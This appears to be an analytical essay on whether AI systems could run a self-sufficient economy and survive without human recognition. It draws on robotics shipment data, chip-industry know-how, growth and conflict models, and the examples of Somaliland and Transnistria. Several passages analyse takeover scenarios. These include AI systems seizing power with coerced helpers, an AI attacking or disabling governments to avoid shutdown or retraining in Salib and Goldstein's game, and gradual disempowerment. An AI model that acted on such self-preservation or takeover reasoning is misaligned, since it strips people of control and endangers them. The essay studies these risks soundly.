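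How long robots last also limits how many can be in service at once. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts more than 50,000 shipments this year. At 50,000 a year, makers could keep 500,000 robots working if each lasted ten years, but fewer than 1,000 if each lasted a week. Lee concedes that AI systems could manage with robots that break every week if they needed only a thousand, but he thinks they would need vastly more.

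### What chip workers know

Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. AI systems could face the same problem.

Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also suggests that the systems may learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

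The approach in the second reply could take too long. A chip can take up to six months to make, so 20 complete attempts in a row could take ten years. Running tests in parallel and checking wafers partway through would shorten this. But without repairs, data centers might lose half their servers in one to three years, which leaves little time for mistakes. AI systems would be much more likely to keep their hardware running if they had learned the work while the experts were still there, which again depends on whether companies had put AI systems in the factories.

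### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and a person can carry the parts to it. He also questions how much a chipmaker would gain from removing its remaining workers, since it would save their salaries but the factory might not run any faster.

Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so the main gain from automation would be more factories, which would be worth much more than the wages saved. Collier adds that a shortage of trained staff has held back chipmaking in the United States. She also wonders who would bother to automate the thousands of less profitable suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots would do it, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay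 writing without a separate project for each.

Binder is less worried about leftover tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. He expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then.

This is a good argument about growth, but it supports Lee's position on independence. Throughout those four doublings, companies would have plenty of people to do the last task and little reason to automate it, so an economy could become 20 times larger and still be unable to run without human workers.

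### Hardware that isn't made of robots

AI systems might also avoid most of this supply chain by inventing a different kind of physical infrastructure. Cotra thinks very capable systems could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds this hard to rule out, which is part of why she disagrees with Lee.

Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but thinks it could take decades. People build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. No factory makes steel or plastic that heals the way a cut finger does.

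Biology shows that fast self-copying is possible. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and suggests merging small creatures like these into large biological robots. But fruit flies get their food from an existing ecosystem, and nobody has shown how to turn them into something that can mine or build.

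### How many people would AI need?

Cotra thinks weaker milestones may be more useful to policymakers than full self-sufficiency. These could measure how many people AI systems would still need, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow instructions. She imagines unskilled workers replacing specialists in a chip factory, wearing cameras on their heads and taking instructions from an AI system through earpieces.

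Lee thinks this kind of society would need tens of millions of workers and would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't tolerate it.

Cotra guesses that AI systems need tens of millions of people today, and Lee agrees. Cotra finds it plausible that the number could fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the work and people doing the rest. Lee doubts that thousands could ever be enough, because the remaining work is spread across the whole world. People climb poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there when its machines get stuck.

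A rough calculation supports Lee. Suppose 20,000 mines, factories and substations each need one person on hand at all hours. Covering the 168 hours of a week takes about five full-time workers per site, allowing for holidays, so the sites need 100,000 people even if each person does only ten minutes of real work a day. Technicians who travelled between sites could reduce this number if repairs could be delayed until they arrived.

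Cotra cares about the exact number because AI systems might seize power. Systems that needed tens of millions of people would have to win over or control much of society, while a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough for systems that needed only a few thousand. Her figure for today is a guess, and she would like somebody to map the whole chain and track how the number changes.

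### How fast could robots multiply?

The two-product economy in the earlier example used up half the machines and power it made. If it put the other half back into production, output would double every round. Human work would double too, from 0.1 hours to about 102 hours after ten rounds, so growth would stop when there were no more workers to hire. If robots did that work, the economy could build more robots and keep growing.

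Binder applied this reasoning to 2017 data on 402 American industries, using the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest growth an economy can sustain. He found that if robots replaced workers, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

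Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes this result, because they account for a small part of output. This partly answers Lee's concern about repairs, since a robot that wears out ten times as fast costs about ten times as much per hour. But a robot that lasts a week instead of five years wears out 260 times as fast, which a tenfold cost increase doesn't cover.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers even faster growth. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases in which AI systems first direct human workers, then run factories that copy themselves, and finally build things atom by atom. The paper discusses a case for output doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would set.

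Sceptics object that services would stay expensive and that new ideas are getting harder to find. Binder replies that neither would stop factories from building more factories with existing technology. Lee's objections are harder to answer because they concern whether robots can take over the work at all. Binder assumes they can once AI matches people at all cognitive work, and leaves open whether that happens in 2030 or 2050. His data also come from a country that imports its most advanced chipmaking machines, so they are probably little help in estimating how fast anyone could make more of these machines.

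Even on his assumptions, the start would be slow. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production would reach tens of millions a year within a few years.

### The robots of 2026

Both Cotra and Lee want to watch how many humanoid robots companies make. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives an estimate of about 19,100, while the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted over 40,000 from China alone. The counts may define humanoids differently, but growth has been very fast, with IDC's figure more than five times that of a year earlier. Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000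 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

If output doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, companies would have built about 102 million humanoids by the end of 2036, which is the bottom of Lee's range. If it doubled only every two years, they would be making 51 million a year by 2046. Slow growth alone therefore wouldn't be enough for Lee's forecast of less than 10% within 20 years to hold. Production would have to stall, or the robots would have to stay too fragile or too limited to finish the job.

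Market researchers expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 shipments by 2030. China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects about 2.6 million a year by 2035. Neither figure would meet Cotra's timetable if self-sufficiency takes 100 million humanoids, though fewer might be enough if specialised machines did most of the work.

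Most of today's humanoids don't do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, and only 13%, fewer than 3,000 robots, went to manufacturing. In 2025, factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots, bringing the total in use to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). So far this fits Lee's prediction that specialised machines will do most of the work. Counterpoint Research's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027, which now looks very ambitious.

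Reliability has improved in controlled settings. In June 2026, robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT (2026) inspected tablets on a real production line for more than 64 hours over six days. They completed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%, or about one failure every ten hours. A person could easily handle those failures, but a factory without people would need another robot to do it.

Robots had more trouble in a less predictable workplace. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a 24-hour test in a Shanghai convenience store in November. Four of six AGIBOT humanoids finished the shift. One couldn't stock shelves, and another walked out of the store after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin. None of these tests lasted long enough to show whether a robot's joints survive for years. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue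 growth* (2026), AGIBOT describes long-term maintenance as a separate challenge from building a prototype.

General-purpose control is advancing too. Robot makers now combine a model that turns images and instructions into movements with a "world model" that predicts what those movements will do. Counterpoint Research says this combination helps robots handle new tasks after few or no examples. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AGIBOT's first factory workstation took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks. However, copying a workstation is much easier than learning a new job.

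Data may be the main constraint. An AGIBOT executive told The Financial Daily that robots might need around 100 million hours of real and simulated experience to make a leap like ChatGPT's. The company had built 20,000 humanoids by September. If all of them recorded eight hours a day, they would collect that much in 21 months, so rising production could help solve the control problem.

Progress on robot hands is harder to judge, because shipment figures don't measure it. In July, *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* (Kulkarni, 2026) still listed dexterity, reliability and data as the main obstacles. Cotra would like to know whether $100 million could buy one excellent robot hand. If so, the problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows; otherwise, engineers would still be missing something basic.

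### Signs to look for by 2029

| What to watch | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid production | 400,000 or more in 2029, mostly for industrial work | Sales level off, or most robots still perform and collect data |
| Repairs | Robots work for months between repairs, and other robots do many of the repairs | Robots still need a technician every few days or weeks |
| Control | One model learns unfamiliar jobs in a day or two | Each new job needs weeks of engineering |
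| Hands | Robots routinely replace cables, pumps and small parts | People can't do these jobs even when steering the robot |
| Chip factories and power plants | Staff numbers fall while output grows, including among repair crews | Output grows but the repair crews don't shrink |

Lee considers humanoids the best early sign. He would treat a rapid rise in their numbers as evidence against his forecast, even if the robots were mediocre. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people still had an essential role. Cotra would give more weight to the last row, because specialised machines could also reduce the number of people AI systems need. That number is not yet falling at TSMC, whose workforce grew in 2025.

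The table can't test Cotra's other route, which relies on self-copying microscopic machines. Evidence for that route would come from laboratories and could appear without further progress in humanoid robots.

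## Could an AI economy survive if people refused to recognise it?

An AI economy that maintained its own hardware would survive if people stopped selling it chips, but it might not survive if they came and took the chips it had. Both count as refusing to recognise it. There are four degrees of refusal:

1. *No trade.* People neither buy from the AI agents nor sell to them.
2. *No legal title or contracts.* Courts and registries ignore the agents' property and agreements, and don't let a company or trust hold anything for them.
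3. *No protection.* Police don't respond when somebody robs the agents or damages their machines.
4. *Active seizure.* Governments send people to take the machines or destroy them.

A government can choose one of these without the others. The table applies each to the compute, repair and power firms, first assuming they buy human-made parts and then assuming they make everything they need.

| Refusal | Firms that buy parts from people | Self-sufficient firms |
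|---|---|---|
| No trade | They shrink once their spare parts run out | They lose customers but keep running |
| No title or contracts | Suppliers want payment in advance, and nobody lends | The firms' own ledger still works |
| No protection | Thefts and guards use up income | Thefts and guards use up machines |
| Active seizure | They stop when officials take the servers | They survive only if they can keep officials out |

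A boycott works slowly, because the compute firm could run for years on its spares and ageing servers. That gives it plenty of time to find a supplier who ignores the boycott.

Without contracts, the firms can still buy chips, but on worse terms. Suppose a chip maker used to deliver $10 million of chips to a firm and wait 90 days for payment. If no court will make the firm pay, the chip maker may ask for payment 180 days before delivery. Paying 270 days earlier costs the firm about $740,000 if it could have earned 10% a year on the money.

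Theft affects self-sufficient firms in the same way as faster wear. In the earlier economy of machines and power, making one machine used up 0.3 machines. If thieves and vandals raised that figure above about 0.91, the economy could no longer replace what it lost. It could survive a lot of ordinary crime, but a government can do far more damage than thieves.

### Somaliland and Transnistria

Nobody has tried to boycott an AI economy, but governments have refused to recognise some human ones for decades. Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has its own government, passports and currency. City governments register land, and clan elders settle many disputes under customary law alongside the state courts. People use the Somaliland shilling for small purchases and often pay larger sums in dollars by phone. Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025, but no other state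 had done so as of May 2026, according to *The Paradox of Progress* (Hoehne and Norman, 2026).

Non-recognition makes borrowing more expensive. Before Israel's decision, the Daily Maverick reported that finance experts estimated non-recognition added 7–8% to the cost of borrowing. If that means percentage points of interest, a $10 million loan costs an extra $700,000 to $800,000 a year. In fDi Intelligence's *The road to recognition*, a Somaliland official says that cheap loans from development banks are hard to get and that investors are unsure what a contract with an unrecognised state is worth. The NATO Association of Canada says weak banking has pushed companies to base themselves in neighbouring countries. Evidence on insurance is thinner. *The recognition of Somaliland*, a pro-recognition paper, states that foreign ships pay higher premiums to use the port of Berbera.

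Somaliland is very poor, with an income of $556 a person according to government figures in Horn Diplomat's *Somaliland Recognition Is Not a Symbolic Diplomatic Luxury*. Lack of recognition can't explain all of this poverty. The Daily Maverick also describes drought and pressure on grazing land, and says the government prefers to blame its lack of recognition.

Outsiders deal with Somaliland when it has something they want. fDi Intelligence reports that DP World, a ports company owned by Dubai, spent $250 million on the port of Berbera in the hope of handling Ethiopia's trade. The Henry Jackson Society's *Somaliland and the Red Sea Corridor* (2026), which argues for British recognition, begins with the territory's position beside a major shipping route.

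Transnistria, a strip of land between Moldova and Ukraine, broke away from Moldova in the early 1990s. It has its own rouble, banks and courts. A business group called Sheriff dominates the economy and, according to the De Facto States Research Unit's *Parliamentary Elections in Transnistria*, controls key state institutions.

Property in Transnistria can have two owners on paper. In 2004 the Transnistrian authorities claimed ownership of fields belonging to farmers from Moldovan-held villages, and demanded rent. The farmers had valid Moldovan titles, but Transnistrian officials controlled the road to the fields. In 2018, after 14 years in which the farmers could not use their land freely, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible because it kept the breakaway government in power.

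Transnistrian companies get around their region's lack of recognition by registering with the authorities in Moldova, which is recognised. Cenusa's *Status Quo Under Pressure* reports that 2,478 had done so by July 2026 in order to sell to the European Union, which takes 77% of the region's exports. An AI agent that holds its money through a limited liability company relies on the company's legal recognition in much the same way.

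Transnistria's main patron is Russia, which keeps up to 1,500 soldiers there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and supplied gas for decades without insisting on payment. The gas stopped on 1 January 2025 because Ukraine had not renewed the transit contract. Russia later paid for gas to arrive by another route, but Cenusa puts the year's total at a third of the earlier volume. Transnistria's exports from January to October were 42% lower than a year before, according to OSW's *Transnistrian gas crisis* (2025). The German Marshall Fund's *Transnistria* reports that the region's GDP fell 18%, while the rest of Moldova's grew 2.7%.

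Both territories survived more than 30 years with little or no recognition, but Transnistria lost much of its industry within a year of losing cheap gas. Losing a supplier can be much more dangerous to an economy that depends on others than lacking legal status.

We can learn less from the comparison about protection and seizure, because these territories are full of people. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that states refusing to recognise South Africa's rule over Namibia should still accept its records of births, deaths and marriages, so that the inhabitants didn't suffer. Moldova insures about 75,000 Transnistrians under its health system, according to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Transnistria is in serious economic crisis*. Governments also hesitate to invade a populated territory because people would die. They would have less reason to hesitate before seizing a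 building full of servers, unless they thought that AI systems could suffer or that people depended on them.

AI agents would have some advantages over these territories. They could copy themselves to another country in hours, and a self-sufficient AI economy wouldn't need a patron state like Russia to supply it with gas.

### Why self-sufficiency doesn't bring security

A self-sufficient economy needs mines, power plants, chip factories and roads, all of which somebody could attack. It may have more to defend than an economy that runs on rented servers. It also has weak points. For example, if one factory makes the chips that every plant needs, destroying it would do the same damage that a boycott would do to an economy that depends on people.

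Becoming self-sufficient could even provoke an attack. While an AI economy needs human-made chips, people can tolerate it because they can cut off the supply later. Once it can make its own chips, force may be the only check people have left, and force will be harder to use as the AI economy grows. A government that expects this has a reason to act early. The AI agents can foresee that too, and may prepare for a fight even though neither side wants one.

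### What it costs to live without recognition

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed a model of two sides that recognise no common authority. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out a version that fits an AI economy and a human one. Each economy has 100 units of resources, which it divides between production and force. The two share everything produced in proportion to their force.

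If the AI economy spends G₁ on force and people spend G₂, total output is 200 − G₁ − G₂, and the AI economy gets

G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (200 − G₁ − G₂).

Suppose neither side spends anything on force and each gets half the output, or 100 units. If the AI economy then moves one unit into force, it gets all of the remaining 199, so peace without arms is not an equilibrium.

Now suppose people spend 50. The AI economy's best reply is also 50:

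| AI economy's spending on force | Its share | Total output | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.3% | 125 | 41.7 |
| 40 | 44.4% | 110 | 48.9 |
| 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 54.5% | 90 | 49.1 |
| 75 | 60% | 75 | 45 |

The same is true for people, so both sides spend 50 and total output is 100 instead of 200. If each side could rely on the other to recognise its property, each would gain 50. This waste can occur without hostility or fighting, because each side must spend to avoid losing its share.

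Being richer doesn't help in this model. If the AI economy has 140 units and people have 60, each still spends 50 on force and ends up with 50. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to gain from production, so it spends a larger share of its resources on force.

Being more productive can even hurt the AI economy. If it makes four units of output from each unit of resources while people make one, it loses four times as much output as they do for each unit it moves into force. In equilibrium, it puts about 42 units of resources into force, people put in about 83, and people get two thirds of the total output. This result assumes that both sides are equally good at turning resources into force. An AI economy that was also four times better at making weapons would not be at a disadvantage.

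Better defences would reduce the waste. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use a number, m, for how strongly extra force affects the outcome, and in the example m is 1. If it fell to 0.5, each side would spend only a third of its resources on force and end up with about 67.

The model includes no way to enforce promises. In a long relationship, each side might hold back because it expects the other to retaliate, as repeat trading partners do. But a side that wins a war may never have to face its rival again, while a firm that cheats a partner still has to trade in the same market. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that caring more about the future can therefore make war more likely, because the winner enjoys a better position for longer.

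### Would legal rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people should give capable AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them, because this would make people safer.

They start from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company gains by shutting it down or retraining it. A system that plans ahead will try to prevent this, and because governments would back the company, the system has a motive to disable them too. In the table, the first number is the AI system's payoff and the second is people's. "Attack" covers anything that permanently defeats the other side, including shutting down the AI system.

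| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a bare right not to be shut down would solve this. Such a right burdens people and gives them nothing in return, so an AI system would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack.

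Each side then does best to keep the peace if the other does, but it still does best to attack if the other attacks, so each needs some assurance about what the other will do. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could provide that assurance, since judges, police and companies mostly follow the law, and a government that granted rights before it had to would show that it meant to trade.

The figure of 1,667 depends on valuing a distant exchange as much as one today. If traders discount the future, more exchanges can make up the difference only if the traders are very patient, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor, so it reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.99, the series is worth 300.

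The relevant comparison is between the yearly gains from trade and the size of the prize. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, trade has to bring in 250 a year to match a prize of 5,000. If there is also a 30% chance each year that the AI system will stop needing anything people sell, trade has to bring in about 1,675 a year.

Critics doubt that people would have much to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI system could gain from hiring people even if it did every job better than they did. Suppose it could repair a server rack using computing time worth $500 in other uses, and a technician would do the job for $200. The system saves $300 by hiring the technician. This works as long as the system is short of computer chips. If it is instead short of energy, which people also need to live, it may do better without people.

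*Comparative advantage and AI* objects, more basically, that the theory of comparative advantage only compares trading with having no contact. It shows that neither party need lose by trading, but not that trading is better than killing the other party and taking what it has. Salib and Goldstein answer that war destroys resources. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% on average, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than that. People could also increase the losses from war, for instance by preparing to wreck the production of advanced chips if they were losing.

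That answer is good for an AI system that might lose, but weaker for a self-sufficient one that expects to win. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a successful attack brings in 5,000 once, while trade keeps bringing in returns. A self-sufficient winner, however, would also keep producing, and without a rival. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain a system powerful enough to defeat people with almost no losses.

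Property rights might also help an AI system become that powerful. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable systems with such rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. A system with property could lose it for breaking the rules, whereas one that expects to be shut down anyway has nothing to lose. Violations would be difficult to catch early, but they would need to be, because a fine can't deter a system strong enough to ignore it.

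The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, calls AI rights a "huge mistake" because people would no longer be allowed to shut the systems down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* replies that courts already weigh one party's rights against another's, and that fair procedures could allow an emergency shutdown. This is legally plausible, but an AI system that knew it could be shut down this way might feel less secure, which would weaken the reason for granting it rights.

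There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, each side would still need the other in future. Rights for AI systems would also be most likely to work under that condition.

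### What refusal would cost people

So far it has been easy for people to refuse to deal with AI agents, because few depend on them. If hospitals, power grids and tax offices ran on the compute firm's servers, a boycott would shut down those services too. A boycott would then be a much weaker threat, because the firm would know how badly it would hurt the boycotters themselves.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could reach this position without an attack by an AI system or a sudden leap in AI capability. Governments and companies listen to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, they need people less. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI firms has a reason to listen to those firms. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but people may end up unable to reverse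 the process.

On this account, people might never refuse recognition. They would still formally own the firms and have the right to vote, but courts, police and ministries would depend on AI systems to carry out any order against them.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Strikes, elections or unrest could slow that progress. The objection is fair because people who are losing their jobs can still vote and block roads. But it doesn't show that a backlash would come in time, and a country that slowed down alone might lose business to another.

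Others see less harm in a slow and lawful transfer of power than in a violent one, but lawful changes can still ruin people. For example, AI firms could outbid farmers for land and use it for solar panels until food became too expensive for many people.

### Two states and one AI economy

Suppose two states must each decide whether to refuse an AI economy or host it. If both refuse, it has nowhere to operate, and each state gets safety worth 4. If either hosts it, it survives and neither gets that safety. A single host earns 3, while two hosts share the business and earn 2 each.

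| | B refuses | B hosts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hosts** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state prefers to refuse if it is confident that the other will. If p is the chance that B refuses, A does better by refusing when 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3. Two states that both want to refuse could still end up as hosts because neither is confident enough that the other will refuse.

If a lone host earned 6 instead of 3, each state would do better by hosting whatever the other did, and trust alone would no longer be enough to prevent it. The states would need an agreement that penalised a lone host by more than 2, perhaps through tariffs, and a way to find hidden server halls. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, other countries gained much of the business.

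Unanimous refusal becomes much less likely as the number of states grows. If each of 190 states independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about 15%. Nearly every government refused to recognise Somaliland, but it still found a port investor and eventually a state that recognised it.

However, not every state has to take part in a refusal while an AI economy depends on human-made chips. The few countries where companies make advanced chips and the machines that print them can cut off its supply, even if a hundred others welcome it. A self-sufficient AI economy needs only land and somebody willing to leave it alone, so a single host might be enough. Opposing states would then have to pressure the host or send soldiers. Governments can therefore agree on an effective refusal much more easily before an AI economy becomes self-sufficient than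 afterwards.

### Where recognition still matters

An AI economy can be self-sufficient without being safe from people, or the reverse. For example, AI agents that controlled a well-defended island could ignore human land registries. But if they had to import their chips, they would need somebody to trade with them, unless they could steal the chips or force people to make them.

Even agents that were safe and self-sufficient might want a legal settlement with people, which *Against Coercion* suggests would also protect them from one another. But they could survive without one.

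| | People can interfere | People can't interfere |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on human production** | Recognition matters for trade, title and protection. Today's AI agents are here. | Recognition matters for trade, because the economy still needs supplies. Title and police protection matter little. |
| **Self-sufficient** | Recognition matters as a promise not to attack. Without it, both sides may spend heavily on force. | Recognition doesn't matter for survival, though trade or human courts might still be useful. |
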